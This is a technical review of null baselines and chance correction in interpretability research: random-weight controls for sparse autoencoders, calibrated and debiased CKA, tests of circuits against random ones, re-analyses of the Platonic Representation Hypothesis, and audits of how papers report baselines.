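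Rare concepts matter because a sparse autoencoder represents each activation as a combination of a few active features out of many. If the input already has this form, multiplying it by random weights changes the direction of each feature but not which features are active. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks made even Gaussian noise look sparser, so the networks may create some of the structure themselves. They did not determine which effect dominates.

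Heap and colleagues did find a difference between random and trained models when they measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In random models, most features responded to only one token or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers", and such features are easy to explain. In trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, and some features covered many tokens but still had accurate explanations. For instance, one feature in layer 8 of Pythia-6.9B responded to phrases about economic development. The earlier finding therefore applies to average scores and does not mean that autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models.

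Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but randomised part of the autoencoder. Their main tests used Gemma-2-2B (width 2,304) and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They froze either the decoder, which contains the directions that the features write, or the encoder, which contains the directions that determine when the features fire, at random values. In a softer version, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

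The soft version came closest to full training. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained autoencoder, and scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90. On a test of causal editing, where the goal is to change one fact about a subject without changing others, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. But it is a weak null because it allows a good deal of learning. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a perpendicular direction, whereas two random directions at this width typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

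Autoencoders with a completely frozen encoder or decoder did worse on most measures. With a frozen decoder, the autoencoder explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5. The exception was predicting a concept from the single best feature, where the frozen decoder matched full training at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to dictionary size, since among tens of thousands of random features, some will align with a concept. Their evidence is strongest against this single-feature test. Their results on the other measures show that high scores do not require fully learned directions, but that learning still helps.

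They also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. No random baseline would have revealed this, because measuring recovery requires knowing the true features.

### Removing the structure of the inputs

A researcher can subtract the similarity that comes from the networks' inputs instead of comparing a score with that of random networks. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat the similarity between inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two networks look alike. They build a table of similarities between the raw inputs and find the multiple of it that best fits each network's own similarity table. They then subtract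 that multiple from the network's table and compare the remainders.

If all the tables are centered, this is a partial correlation. Let a be the CKA between two networks and b₁ and b₂ their CKAs with the raw inputs. The adjusted score is then

(a − b₁b₂) / √((1 − b₁²)(1 − b₂²))

Suppose two random networks have a CKA score of 0.85 with each other and 0.9 each with the inputs, while two trained networks score 0.80 with each other and 0.7 each with the inputs. The random pair has the higher standard score, but the adjusted scores are 0.21 for the random pair and 0.61 for the trained pair. Cui and colleagues also remove negative eigenvalues from the remainders, because CKA requires valid kernels, so their values differ somewhat from the ones this formula gives.

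They found such a reversal in the first layer of ResNet-18, an image network. Two random versions had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned copy. After the adjustment, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72. These figures come from only 20 images and the standard estimator, so finite-sample bias may inflate all four. If the effective dimension were 5, shuffled data would score 0.26.

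Cui and colleagues also ran a larger test of whether each score could distinguish related networks from random ones. They compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with one trained on ImageNet. For the null, they made 50 random networks from the ImageNet network, either by adding large random numbers to its weights or by permuting the weights within each layer. In the fourth of eight blocks, adjusted CKA identified all 50 related pairs against both nulls. Standard CKA identified none against the noisy networks and 28% against the permuted ones. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4%.

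The adjustment assumes that input similarity adds to whatever else a layer represents, which is less plausible in deep layers. It also removes learned similarity that matches the input similarity. If both networks learn to group pictures of the sky, and blue pixels already make those pictures alike, the regression discards part of what the networks learned. A low adjusted score can therefore mean that the networks learned nothing in common, or that the similarities they learned were already present in the raw pixels.

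### Which networks to compare

An untrained baseline can compare a trained network with an untrained one, or two untrained networks with each other, and these two comparisons can give very different scores. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta ran both a shuffled and an untrained control on the final hidden layers of three image networks, using debiased CKA and 2,048 inputs. The shuffled control scored at most 0.0005, which is within one standard deviation of zero. Comparing each trained network with an untrained one of the same design gave scores of 0.010 to 0.058. These are tiny, but they are 14 to 84 null standard deviations above zero, so a permutation test would find all three significant.

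Trained networks of different designs scored 0.36 to 0.54 with each other. Concluding that training produced nearly all of this similarity would require a comparison between two untrained networks. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, untrained networks averaged 0.223 among themselves but scored near the floor when compared with trained ones, so comparing trained with untrained networks would miss this similarity. Individual dimensions of the trained models scored between 0.0003 and 0.54, so 0.223 is well within the range of learned representations.

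Bures similarity, another score in Armenta's study, was 0.26 to 0.29 even for shuffled pairs, whose inputs no longer correspond. A random GoogLeNet scored 0.38 against its trained counterpart, and trained networks of different designs scored 0.48 to 0.60. Without the shuffled and random-network controls, a reader could take a score of 0.5 as evidence of strong similarity, although shuffled pairs score about half that.

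### Random circuits inside a trained network

Researchers can also keep the trained weights and randomise which part of the network they select. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) did this for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits do and whether removing it does more damage than removing random ones. The researcher chooses the size of the random circuits. Beating circuits of the same size is the minimum standard, because a random set of edges will rarely perform a task. Larger random circuits are harder to beat, since some of them contain the whole candidate circuit.

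Three stricter tests compare the circuit with an ideal one:

- The equivalence test asks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on an example.
- The independence test removes the circuit and asks whether the performance of the remaining network is still related to that of the full model. It measures this with HSIC, the quantity underlying CKA, and a permutation test.
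- The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. It adds random paths to the circuit, removes an edge from them and uses the resulting change in performance as the null for removing one of the circuit's own edges.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. The two synthetic circuits, built into a model by hand, behaved as ideal circuits should. Of the four discovered in trained models, the induction circuit, which continues repeated text, passed two of the strict tests, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed the minimality test. All four were far better than random circuits, although two could lose 20% of their edges with little effect.

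In the strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes unless the test detects a flaw. A small dataset makes these tests easier to pass but makes the comparison with random circuits harder to pass. None of these tests uses an untrained network, so they show that a circuit is special within its model but don't rule out that the same discovery method would also find a circuit in an untrained network.

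### Choosing among computational nulls

A random network is too strict a baseline for some claims and too lenient for others. It is too strict if the claim is only that a layer contains some information, because the layer still contains that information even if it was inherited from the input. For example, a monitor that detects dangerous requests from a model's activations is still useful even if it could also detect them from a random network's activations. Heap and colleagues add that a random network does perform a simple computation, which an autoencoder may describe correctly.

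Outscoring a random network can be weak evidence for a particular learned mechanism, because training also changes the scale of the weights, the sparsity of the activations and much else, any of which could raise a score. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured how well the input can be recovered at each layer of nine image models, then used eight controls to test which properties of the trained networks account for the gap between trained and random versions. Matching the sparsity of the activations removed 87% of the squared gap in AlexNet and 79% in SqueezeNet. Transferring the batch-normalisation settings, which rescale each channel, removed 87% in DenseNet121 and 67% in EfficientNet-B0. In four of the nine models, none of the controls accounted for the gap.

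The result can depend on how the network is randomised. In the third block of Cui and colleagues' networks, standard CKA identified every related pair when the baseline was networks with permuted weights, but none when it was networks with added noise. In Heap and colleagues' study, random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than its actual starting weights did. The choice of baseline matters most when a researcher wants to report that training made a difference, because a baseline less similar to the trained model makes that difference look larger.

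Méloux and colleagues list several more specific nulls and argue that most are cheap, because they require no retraining.

| Null | Question it answers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Did training contribute anything? | Changes many properties at once |
| Trained embeddings, random blocks | Do the later blocks add to the embeddings? | Embeddings already contain learned information |
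| One block re-initialised | Does this block contribute? | Later blocks receive unfamiliar activations |
| Partly trained checkpoint | When during training did the property appear? | Requires saved checkpoints |
| Random rotation of the activations | Do the individual neurons or axes matter? | Cannot change scores that ignore rotation |

Random rotations cannot serve as a null for linear CKA, canonical correlations or nearest-neighbour overlap, because rotating a representation changes none of them. Rotations are useful for testing claims about particular neurons, for which Gurnee and colleagues used random mixtures of neurons.

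Partly trained checkpoints avoid the unnatural activations of a fully random network, but they only show when in training a score rises. A property may still be learned even if its score is already high after 1% of training. Re-initialising one block tests a narrower claim about that block, and measuring the score directly after it avoids the effect of unfamiliar activations on later blocks.

Even with the null fixed, the rest of the analysis can determine which network scores higher. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reported that an untrained image network matched the primary visual cortex (V1) better than a trained one with 224-pixel images, but not with 32-pixel images, the size used in training. The paper concluded that comparisons with the brain always need an untrained baseline, run at the training resolution.

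Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traced this lead to a preprocessing choice. Each person's responses to all 720 images came from a single scanning session, so the voxel responses shared a common profile unrelated to any particular image. Subtracting this profile reduced the untrained network's lead in RSA from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset with standard preprocessing, none of 28 analysis variants favoured the untrained network. When Leutenegger left the common profile in, the untrained network led by 0.116 and was ahead in all eight people.

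In both datasets, a regression predicted V1 voxel responses better from the trained network's features than from those of networks with random weights. But a baseline that used only the images' luminance and contrast predicted the responses better than any of the networks, so for V1 it was harder to beat than random weights.

Untrained networks sometimes perform far worse than trained ones. *Reason to Play* (2026) compared language models that reason step by step with brain recordings of people learning video games. Earlier work had found that untrained networks could approach trained ones on such recordings, so the study added versions of three Qwen 3.5 models with random weights. The trained versions predicted brain activity 6.4 to 6.9 times as well as the random ones.

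## Re-analyses of the claim that vision and language models converge

Comparing trained networks with untrained ones tests whether training makes networks more alike. A stronger, much-discussed claim is that networks grow more alike as they improve, even when one was trained only on images and the other only on text. Several groups have re-examined this claim with chance-corrected scores. They drew different conclusions, despite using many of the same models and often the same 1,024 inputs.

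### The hypothesis and the original evidence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their objectives, data or modality (kind of input). The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and larger models supposedly recover more of the reality behind them.

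The theoretical argument assumes an idealised world of separate events. A network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations picked at random. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to two observations approaches their pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. If every event has one image and one caption, and no two events share either, then two images occur together as often as their captions do. A vision network and a language network will therefore learn the same similarities, apart from a constant.

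This argument predicts that two networks will agree on how similar any two inputs are, whether the inputs are close or distant. Real captions leave out much of what an image shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that this missing information may limit how closely two networks can agree. In a preliminary test, alignment, their term for similarity between representations, was higher when captions were more detailed.

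The main evidence comes from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Vision transformers processed the images, and language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families processed the captions. Huh and colleagues averaged each language model's activations over the tokens of a caption, clipped extreme values and scaled every vector to length 1. They then computed mutual nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10 for all pairs of layers and kept the highest score. This score rose roughly with how well the language model predicts text, and reached 0.16.

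Chance explains little of the 0.16 alignment score. The chance level for one pair of layers is 0.0098, and the best of 1,000 unrelated layer pairs would reach about 0.013. But the highest possible score is 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They considered CKA too strict because it also compares how two models relate things that have nothing to do with each other, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They then tested a hybrid score that applies CKA's comparison only to inputs that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both models. The trend became clearer as k fell from 1,024. Preferring a measure partly because it shows a trend is a form of selection, but the later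 studies found the same trend in neighbour overlap when they repeated the original analysis.

### Calibration removes most of the trend in CKA

Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The models' widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs, so the chance level of standard CKA could differ greatly between pairs. They took the highest score over all layer pairs and calibrated it against the highest scores obtained after shuffling.

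| Measure | Correlation with language-model quality, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in neighbour overlap remained after calibration because the chance level, k/(n − 1), is the same for every pair of models, so calibration subtracts nearly the same amount from each score.

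Gröger and colleagues then checked whether the models also agree on how far apart neighbours are. They used a version of CKA that responds only to small distances, and found no alignment after calibration. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Their Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis therefore says only that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. It is a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, because two models that agree on all distances must also agree on all neighbours, but they can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances.

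Comparisons of video encoders with language models gave a similar result. Calibrated CKA showed no trend, while neighbour overlap rose with language-model size for the two larger video encoders. With the smaller encoders, a better language model made little difference.

Calibration reduced the CKA trend's correlation from 0.86 to 0.45, so the trend weakened but did not disappear. The finding also concerns only whether global similarity grows as models improve, not whether the models are globally similar at all.

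### Neighbours among millions of samples

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the nearest-neighbour evidence in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection of 1,024 varied images, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles, so a vision model and a language model will both pick them. In a collection of millions, the two models may make different but reasonable choices. The vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

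To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger and larger collections, up to 1 million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from the web. They mainly compared the vision model DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA-3B.

| Collection size | Overlap at k = 1 | Overlap at k = 10 | Chance level at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.0098 |
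| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |

Subtracting chance hardly changes these figures. It lowers the first k = 10 score by about 0.009 and the second by less than a millionth, so the fall does not come from removing finite-sample bias. Relative to chance, overlap rose from about 14 times the chance level to about 12,000 times. Koepke and colleagues give a ratio of about 800 for 15 million samples, but that figure fits the chance level for 1 million. They argue that the ratio to chance is irrelevant, because two identical representations would share all their neighbours in a collection of any size.

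The larger collection changed the scale of the comparison. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 inputs but less than the nearest millionth of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues increased k with the size of the collection to always cover the nearest 1%, overlap stayed stable. At 15 million samples, this means comparing lists of 150,000 neighbours, which can agree even if the models only sort inputs into the same broad categories. A sample of 1,024 cannot test for much finer agreement, because even one neighbour is about 0.1% of the sample.

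Overlap remained much higher between models of the same modality, at 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models. Some of these pairs are expected to be similar, such as OpenLLaMA-3B and the larger OpenLLaMA-13B, but others have different training objectives, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder. A large collection therefore doesn't reduce overlap to nearly zero for every pair.

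Koepke and colleagues also ruled out several simpler explanations. Overlap still fell as the collection grew when they chose the best layers again at each size and calibrated the scores, and when they used larger models or other model families. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores but did not stop the decline. If anything, the overlap at the largest sizes is too high, since most of the remaining matches were near-duplicate images that their filter had missed.

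The tendency of better language models to align better with DINOv2 also depended on scale. With a million pairs, it disappeared at k = 10 but returned at k = 10,000, the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues therefore object to the word "local" in Gröger and colleagues' conclusion. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are local compared with all pairs of inputs, but too coarse to show whether two models organise similar inputs in the same way.

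### Newer models and finer distinctions

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continued in newer language models. Using the original 1,024 pairs and 55 language models, they compared alignment with scores on tests of science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. A line fitted to the original study's models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did, so alignment seemed to have levelled off. The old trend partly continued when alignment was compared with performance on text prediction and on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The only vision models tested were DINOv2 models, so their limitations could also have held alignment down.

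To see what the two modalities share, they used ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and had another model write captions of different lengths. They used the similarity between two vision models as a ceiling. Vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of this ceiling on CKA but only 51% to 58% on RSA, which here compares how the two models rank the distances between all pairs of images.

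The measures differ because they weight fine structure differently. CKA gives most weight to the directions with the highest variance, and three of them carried 80% of its weight for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B. When Koepke and colleagues kept only those three directions, the RSA score was 0.75. Adding all the others lowered it to 0.55. For pairs within one modality, adding them lowered the score by at most 0.02. The minor directions therefore contain structure that models share within a modality but not across the two.

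Alignment rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the ceiling, so missing detail explains only part of the gap. Missing detail also affects Gröger and colleagues' results, because they used the short original captions. On the same 1,024 images, calibrated CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82 as the generated captions got longer, and was lower with the original ones. Short captions may therefore have hidden some global similarity in Gröger and colleagues' data. Testing longer captions alone does not show whether the short ones also hid a trend with model quality.

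### How calibrating a maximum can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues reply to both groups. They object to how Gröger and colleagues combine calibration with a search over layers. The chance level of CKA, meaning its average on shuffled data, depends on the effective dimensions of the two layers, so it differs between layers of one model. The highest score on shuffled inputs will therefore usually come from the layer pair with the highest chance level, while the highest score on correctly paired inputs may come from a different layer pair.

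In a hypothetical example, a researcher compares a small and a large language model with the same vision model. For simplicity, each language model has only two layers, and the calibration threshold equals the highest shuffled average.

| | Small language model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer, CKA | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Early layer, shuffled average | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Middle layer, CKA | 0.30 | 0.36 |
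| Middle layer, shuffled average | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Highest CKA | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Threshold for the highest CKA | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated highest CKA | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated CKA of the middle layer | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The middle layer has the highest CKA in both models, and the large model's score there is higher than the small model's. But the large model's early layer spreads its variance over many directions, which raises that layer's chance level to 0.20. This early layer sets the threshold for the whole model, so after calibration the large model appears less similar to the vision model than the small one does. If the researcher calibrates the middle layer on its own, the large model still scores higher.

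The calibrated maximum remains a valid test of whether two models are related at all. But it can be misleading when used to compare models of different sizes, because its threshold can grow with size for reasons unrelated to the matching layers. Neighbour overlap and debiased CKA avoid this problem because each has the same chance level at every layer.

Shi and colleagues tested the convergence claim on four families of language models, comparing each with 17 vision models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over the vision models.

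| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Trend in highest CKA, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the chance threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size and the threshold by only 0.006, so the score still rose with model size after calibration. Shi and colleagues could predict the thresholds from each model's features alone, without comparing models. Combined with the raw scores, these predictions correctly identified which of two model pairs would score higher after calibration in 352 of 357 comparisons involving Pythia and left the other five undecided.

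They then fixed the layer in advance, in the middle or at the end of the network. With the original preprocessing, calibration did not change the sign of the CKA trend at either depth in any of the four families. When they used debiased CKA or neighbour overlap and took the maximum over layers, calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06. They conclude that the procedure may have caused the loss of the trend in Gröger and colleagues' study, and that global convergence remains an open question.

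The evidence for the mechanism is strong, but the mechanism doesn't fully explain the LLaMA-1 result. In the invented example, calibrating each layer before taking the maximum restores the larger model's lead. Shi and colleagues predicted that the same change would preserve the trend on LLaMA-1, but the trend reversed to −0.88. A mismatch between the layer that sets the threshold and the layer that gives the highest score cannot explain this reversal. Chance levels may also rise with model size in the best-matching layers, in which case calibration would be correctly removing part of the trend.

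Another weakness is that LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three model sizes each. Three sizes have only six possible orders, so no trend in either family can have a p-value below 1/6. Averaging over 17 vision models doesn't help much, because all of them are compared with the same three language models in each family.

Preprocessing matters at least as much as calibration. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap after the shuffled average is subtracted. For both figures, extreme activations were clipped, as in Huh and colleagues' work. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors to length 1 without clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. This result covers one model family at one depth, but it shows that even the trend in neighbour overlap, which survives every form of calibration, can depend on how researchers treat a few extreme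 values.

### Is the fall in neighbour overlap a change of scale?

Shi and colleagues begin their reply to Koepke and colleagues with the boundary between the tenth and eleventh nearest neighbours. Two models' neighbour lists differ when an input falls inside this boundary for one model and outside it for the other. As the collection grows, the boundary moves closer to the query, so smaller disagreements about distance can make the lists differ. Overlap at a fixed k therefore measures agreement over shorter and shorter distances.

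They measured this on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard image set. With k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collections grew. Chance matters more here than in Koepke and colleagues' study, because in the smallest collection two random sets of ten neighbours out of 255 overlap by 0.039 on average. Subtracting chance reduces the fall from a factor of about 11 to about 7.

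The loss of overlap was different for other pairs of models. Four pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed lost almost none. For pairs of vision models, the median rate of decline implies a loss of more than half the overlap over the whole range. When the ratio of k to n was equal, the medians for k = 10 and k = 100 agreed to within 4%, so scores from collections of different sizes are comparable at the same ratio.

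These results largely support Koepke and colleagues' measurements. Both groups find that overlap is stable when k grows with n, and that it falls more between vision and language models than between models of the same modality. Even if the fall is treated as a change of scale, the models still disagree at the finer scale. But the scores for 1,024 and 15 million samples then measure agreement at different scales, so the second doesn't show that the first is wrong.

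In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for global agreement without CKA. They connected each model's inputs by a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs with the smallest total length. They then counted the links two models shared and calibrated the highest count over layers. This overlap rose with model capability, much as neighbour overlap did. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, both scores fell and their trends flattened. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both globally and locally, but much less on distances.

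Shi and colleagues doubt that the trees add much to the nearest-neighbour result. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The remaining links, which hold the global information, overlapped more than expected by chance in nearly all pairs but showed no clear trend with size.

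Two models could also rank the distances between inputs in the same order but stretch them differently. They would then have the same neighbours and the same trees, yet could score low on CKA. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting the distances of one model to those of the other. Allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained at most about another 0.1% of the mismatch. Vision and language models therefore order the distances differently, and different stretching cannot account for the low scores.

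### Replies and newer evidence

Huh and colleagues do not appear to have replied formally to these studies. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the hypothesis's four authors, for discussing their disagreements openly. In a January 2026 *Quanta* article, excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, Isola argued that identifying what models have in common explains more than studying how they differ. Alexei Efros, who co-authored Koepke and colleagues' study and formerly advised three of the hypothesis's four authors, said of them, "I think they're wrong, but that's what science is about." Neither comment addresses the calibration results. Isola's later work with Wang and Cheung on averaging over generated tokens uses debiased CKA, which avoids the bias that Gröger and colleagues describe.

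Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how directions in a layer affect a model's output. For each word, they found the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. The arrangement of 1,456 such directions was similar across language models from different families, with a debiased CKA of 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words gave 0.002, and using only the models' output weights, without the intermediate layers, gave 0.64. The second baseline is more informative because it shows how much of the similarity the intermediate layers add.

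They also tested whether the directions work in another model. They fitted a rotation between a language model and image classifiers that had never seen text, using just under 600 class names, and tested it on 120 other classes. Adding the rotated direction for a word to a classifier's activations raised the score of that class above almost all others. Overfitting cannot explain success on these held-out classes, so this is good evidence that the two modalities arrange concepts alike well beyond immediate neighbours. But the concepts are words and object classes, and Koepke and colleagues also find agreement at this coarse level. As language models grew, the similarity between them levelled off at about 1 billion parameters.

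LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proves a version of the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the representation of one observation from that of another. Under the theorem, separately trained JEPAs learn the same representation up to a rotation if each training pair consists of two observations of one scene and the mismatch between them is otherwise bounded. Next-token language models do not meet this condition because they learn from parts of a single document. In experiments, a text JEPA with 109 million parameters aligned better with two image encoders than language models with up to 72 billion parameters did. If this result holds, the training objective matters more than size, and a weak trend among language models is little evidence about whether convergence is possible.

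### Which measurement would decide it

Gröger et al., Koepke et al. and Shi et al. all find that vision and language models share structure well above chance, and that with the original preprocessing, the overlap of the nearest 1% of neighbours rises with language-model quality. They also agree that raw CKA scores need a correction for chance before they can be used to compare models of different sizes.

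Gröger and Koepke disagree partly about terminology, since the nearest 1% is "local" compared with a measure that uses all pairs and "coarse" compared with the ten nearest of 15 million. Gröger and Shi disagree about the factual question of whether similarity over all pairs of inputs grows as language models improve.

Researchers could settle that question by computing debiased CKA at layers fixed in advance, or by choosing the layers on one set of image–caption pairs and measuring similarity on another. Testing more model sizes would help much more than adding images, because chance variation in debiased CKA is already negligible with 1,024 pairs. With five sizes in a family, the probability that similarity rises with every increase in size by chance is 1 in 120, compared with 1 in 6 for three sizes. Researchers should use detailed captions and report results with and without clipping, since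 the choice of captions or clipping could otherwise decide the outcome.

Testing for agreement on fine structure requires a different experiment, with millions of pairs and several ratios of k to n. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, overlap between vision and language models should rise with model quality at every ratio and approach the overlap between two vision models. If the models share only coarse structure, overlap should rise with model quality at a ratio of 1% but stay flat at much smaller ratios. Koepke and colleagues found the second pattern in a test on a million pairs, using DINOv2 as the vision model and mostly older language models.

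## How often published claims report a baseline

Several groups have re-examined the claim that vision and language models converge, but most published similarity scores have not been re-examined. No one appears to have published a count of how many interpretability or alignment papers report a permutation null, an untrained-network baseline or a debiased estimator, so any percentage would be a guess.

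Researchers have different impressions of how common baselines are. Hewitt and Liang wrote in 2019 that probing papers tended to compare their accuracies with those from random representations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) lists missing sanity checks, such as tests on random models or scrambled labels, among the pitfalls of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal components behind a model's behaviour. Neither remark is based on a count, and both could be true, since they concern different methods and were made seven years apart.

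### Audits of how researchers support their claims

Existing audits measure related problems. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether mechanistic papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment supports a causal claim. For example, researchers often replace part of a network's activations and observe how the output changes. To infer from this which pathway normally produces the behaviour, they must assume that the replacement has not activated a different pathway that is normally inactive.

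One coder assessed ten papers from four areas of the field. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six partly discussed them. Five papers used a validation metric, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, to support a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Three more did so with caveats.

Two follow-up audits, one of 30 papers and one of 20 of those 30, also found no such section. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, so they would have missed a section in the body of a paper. The audits are therefore almost no evidence of what the papers contain. That leaves the ten papers that Lin and Liu chose deliberately. Even if they had drawn those at random, finding no such section in ten papers would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

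The coders also disagreed a lot. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, much as calibration rescales CKA. Two coders agreed on whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions for 57% of the 30 papers, but chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement, so kappa was only 0.26. Kappa was 0.43 for whether a validation metric stood in for assumptions, and the number of papers where it did ranged from 19 to 26 depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. They argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case because it shows that papers do not state assumptions in a recognisable form. It could equally mean that abstracts contain too little information to code.

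None of these codes records whether a paper reports a null baseline. A paper could report a permutation test and an untrained control but have no section on assumptions, or the reverse.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. It ranks both on three levels: observation, intervention and counterfactual reasoning. A probe is an observational method, so a researcher who trains one and writes that the model "encodes" a concept is making a counterfactual claim from observational evidence. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supports (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%).

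Seven language models classified every claim. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the wording, which missed the threshold of 0.6 fixed in advance. The result also depends partly on conventions for reading small words, such as treating "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists. Dropping the cases that rest only on such conventions lowers the rate to 47.0%. The paper warns against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable. The rate also cannot serve as a proxy for missing baselines, because a linear probe sits on the lowest rung whether or not the researchers shuffled the labels.

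### Audits of testing and statistics

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, came closer to the statistical question, but they studied benchmarks, the standard tests of what language models can do. From 46,114 conference papers, they selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Only 16.0% of these used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Twenty-nine experts coded the papers, and 46 papers received a second review. Agreement between reviewers, averaged over 30 questions, was a kappa of 0.524, which in the version used corresponds to 76% raw agreement on a yes-or-no question.

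That rate doesn't apply to interpretability, and error bars would not reveal a biased score. Under this audit, reporting a standard CKA of 0.8 between unrelated layers with a narrow confidence interval would count as good practice, while reporting a shuffled average without error bars might not.

Another audit shows how much a search method can determine a result. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. A keyword filter kept 253 of them, and three people scored each one and settled disagreements together. At least 128 papers, or 0.7% of the 18,254, tested an explanation on people.

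A keyword filter excluded the other 18,001 papers, and nobody read them. The filter searched titles and abstracts for a word such as "human" or "user" followed by one such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list does not include "study", so the filter could miss a paper whose abstract reports a "user study", which makes the 0.7% a minimum. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%, but they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which about one in five evaluated explanations with users. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the survey's share is nearly 30 times higher, and that gap is too large to dismiss.

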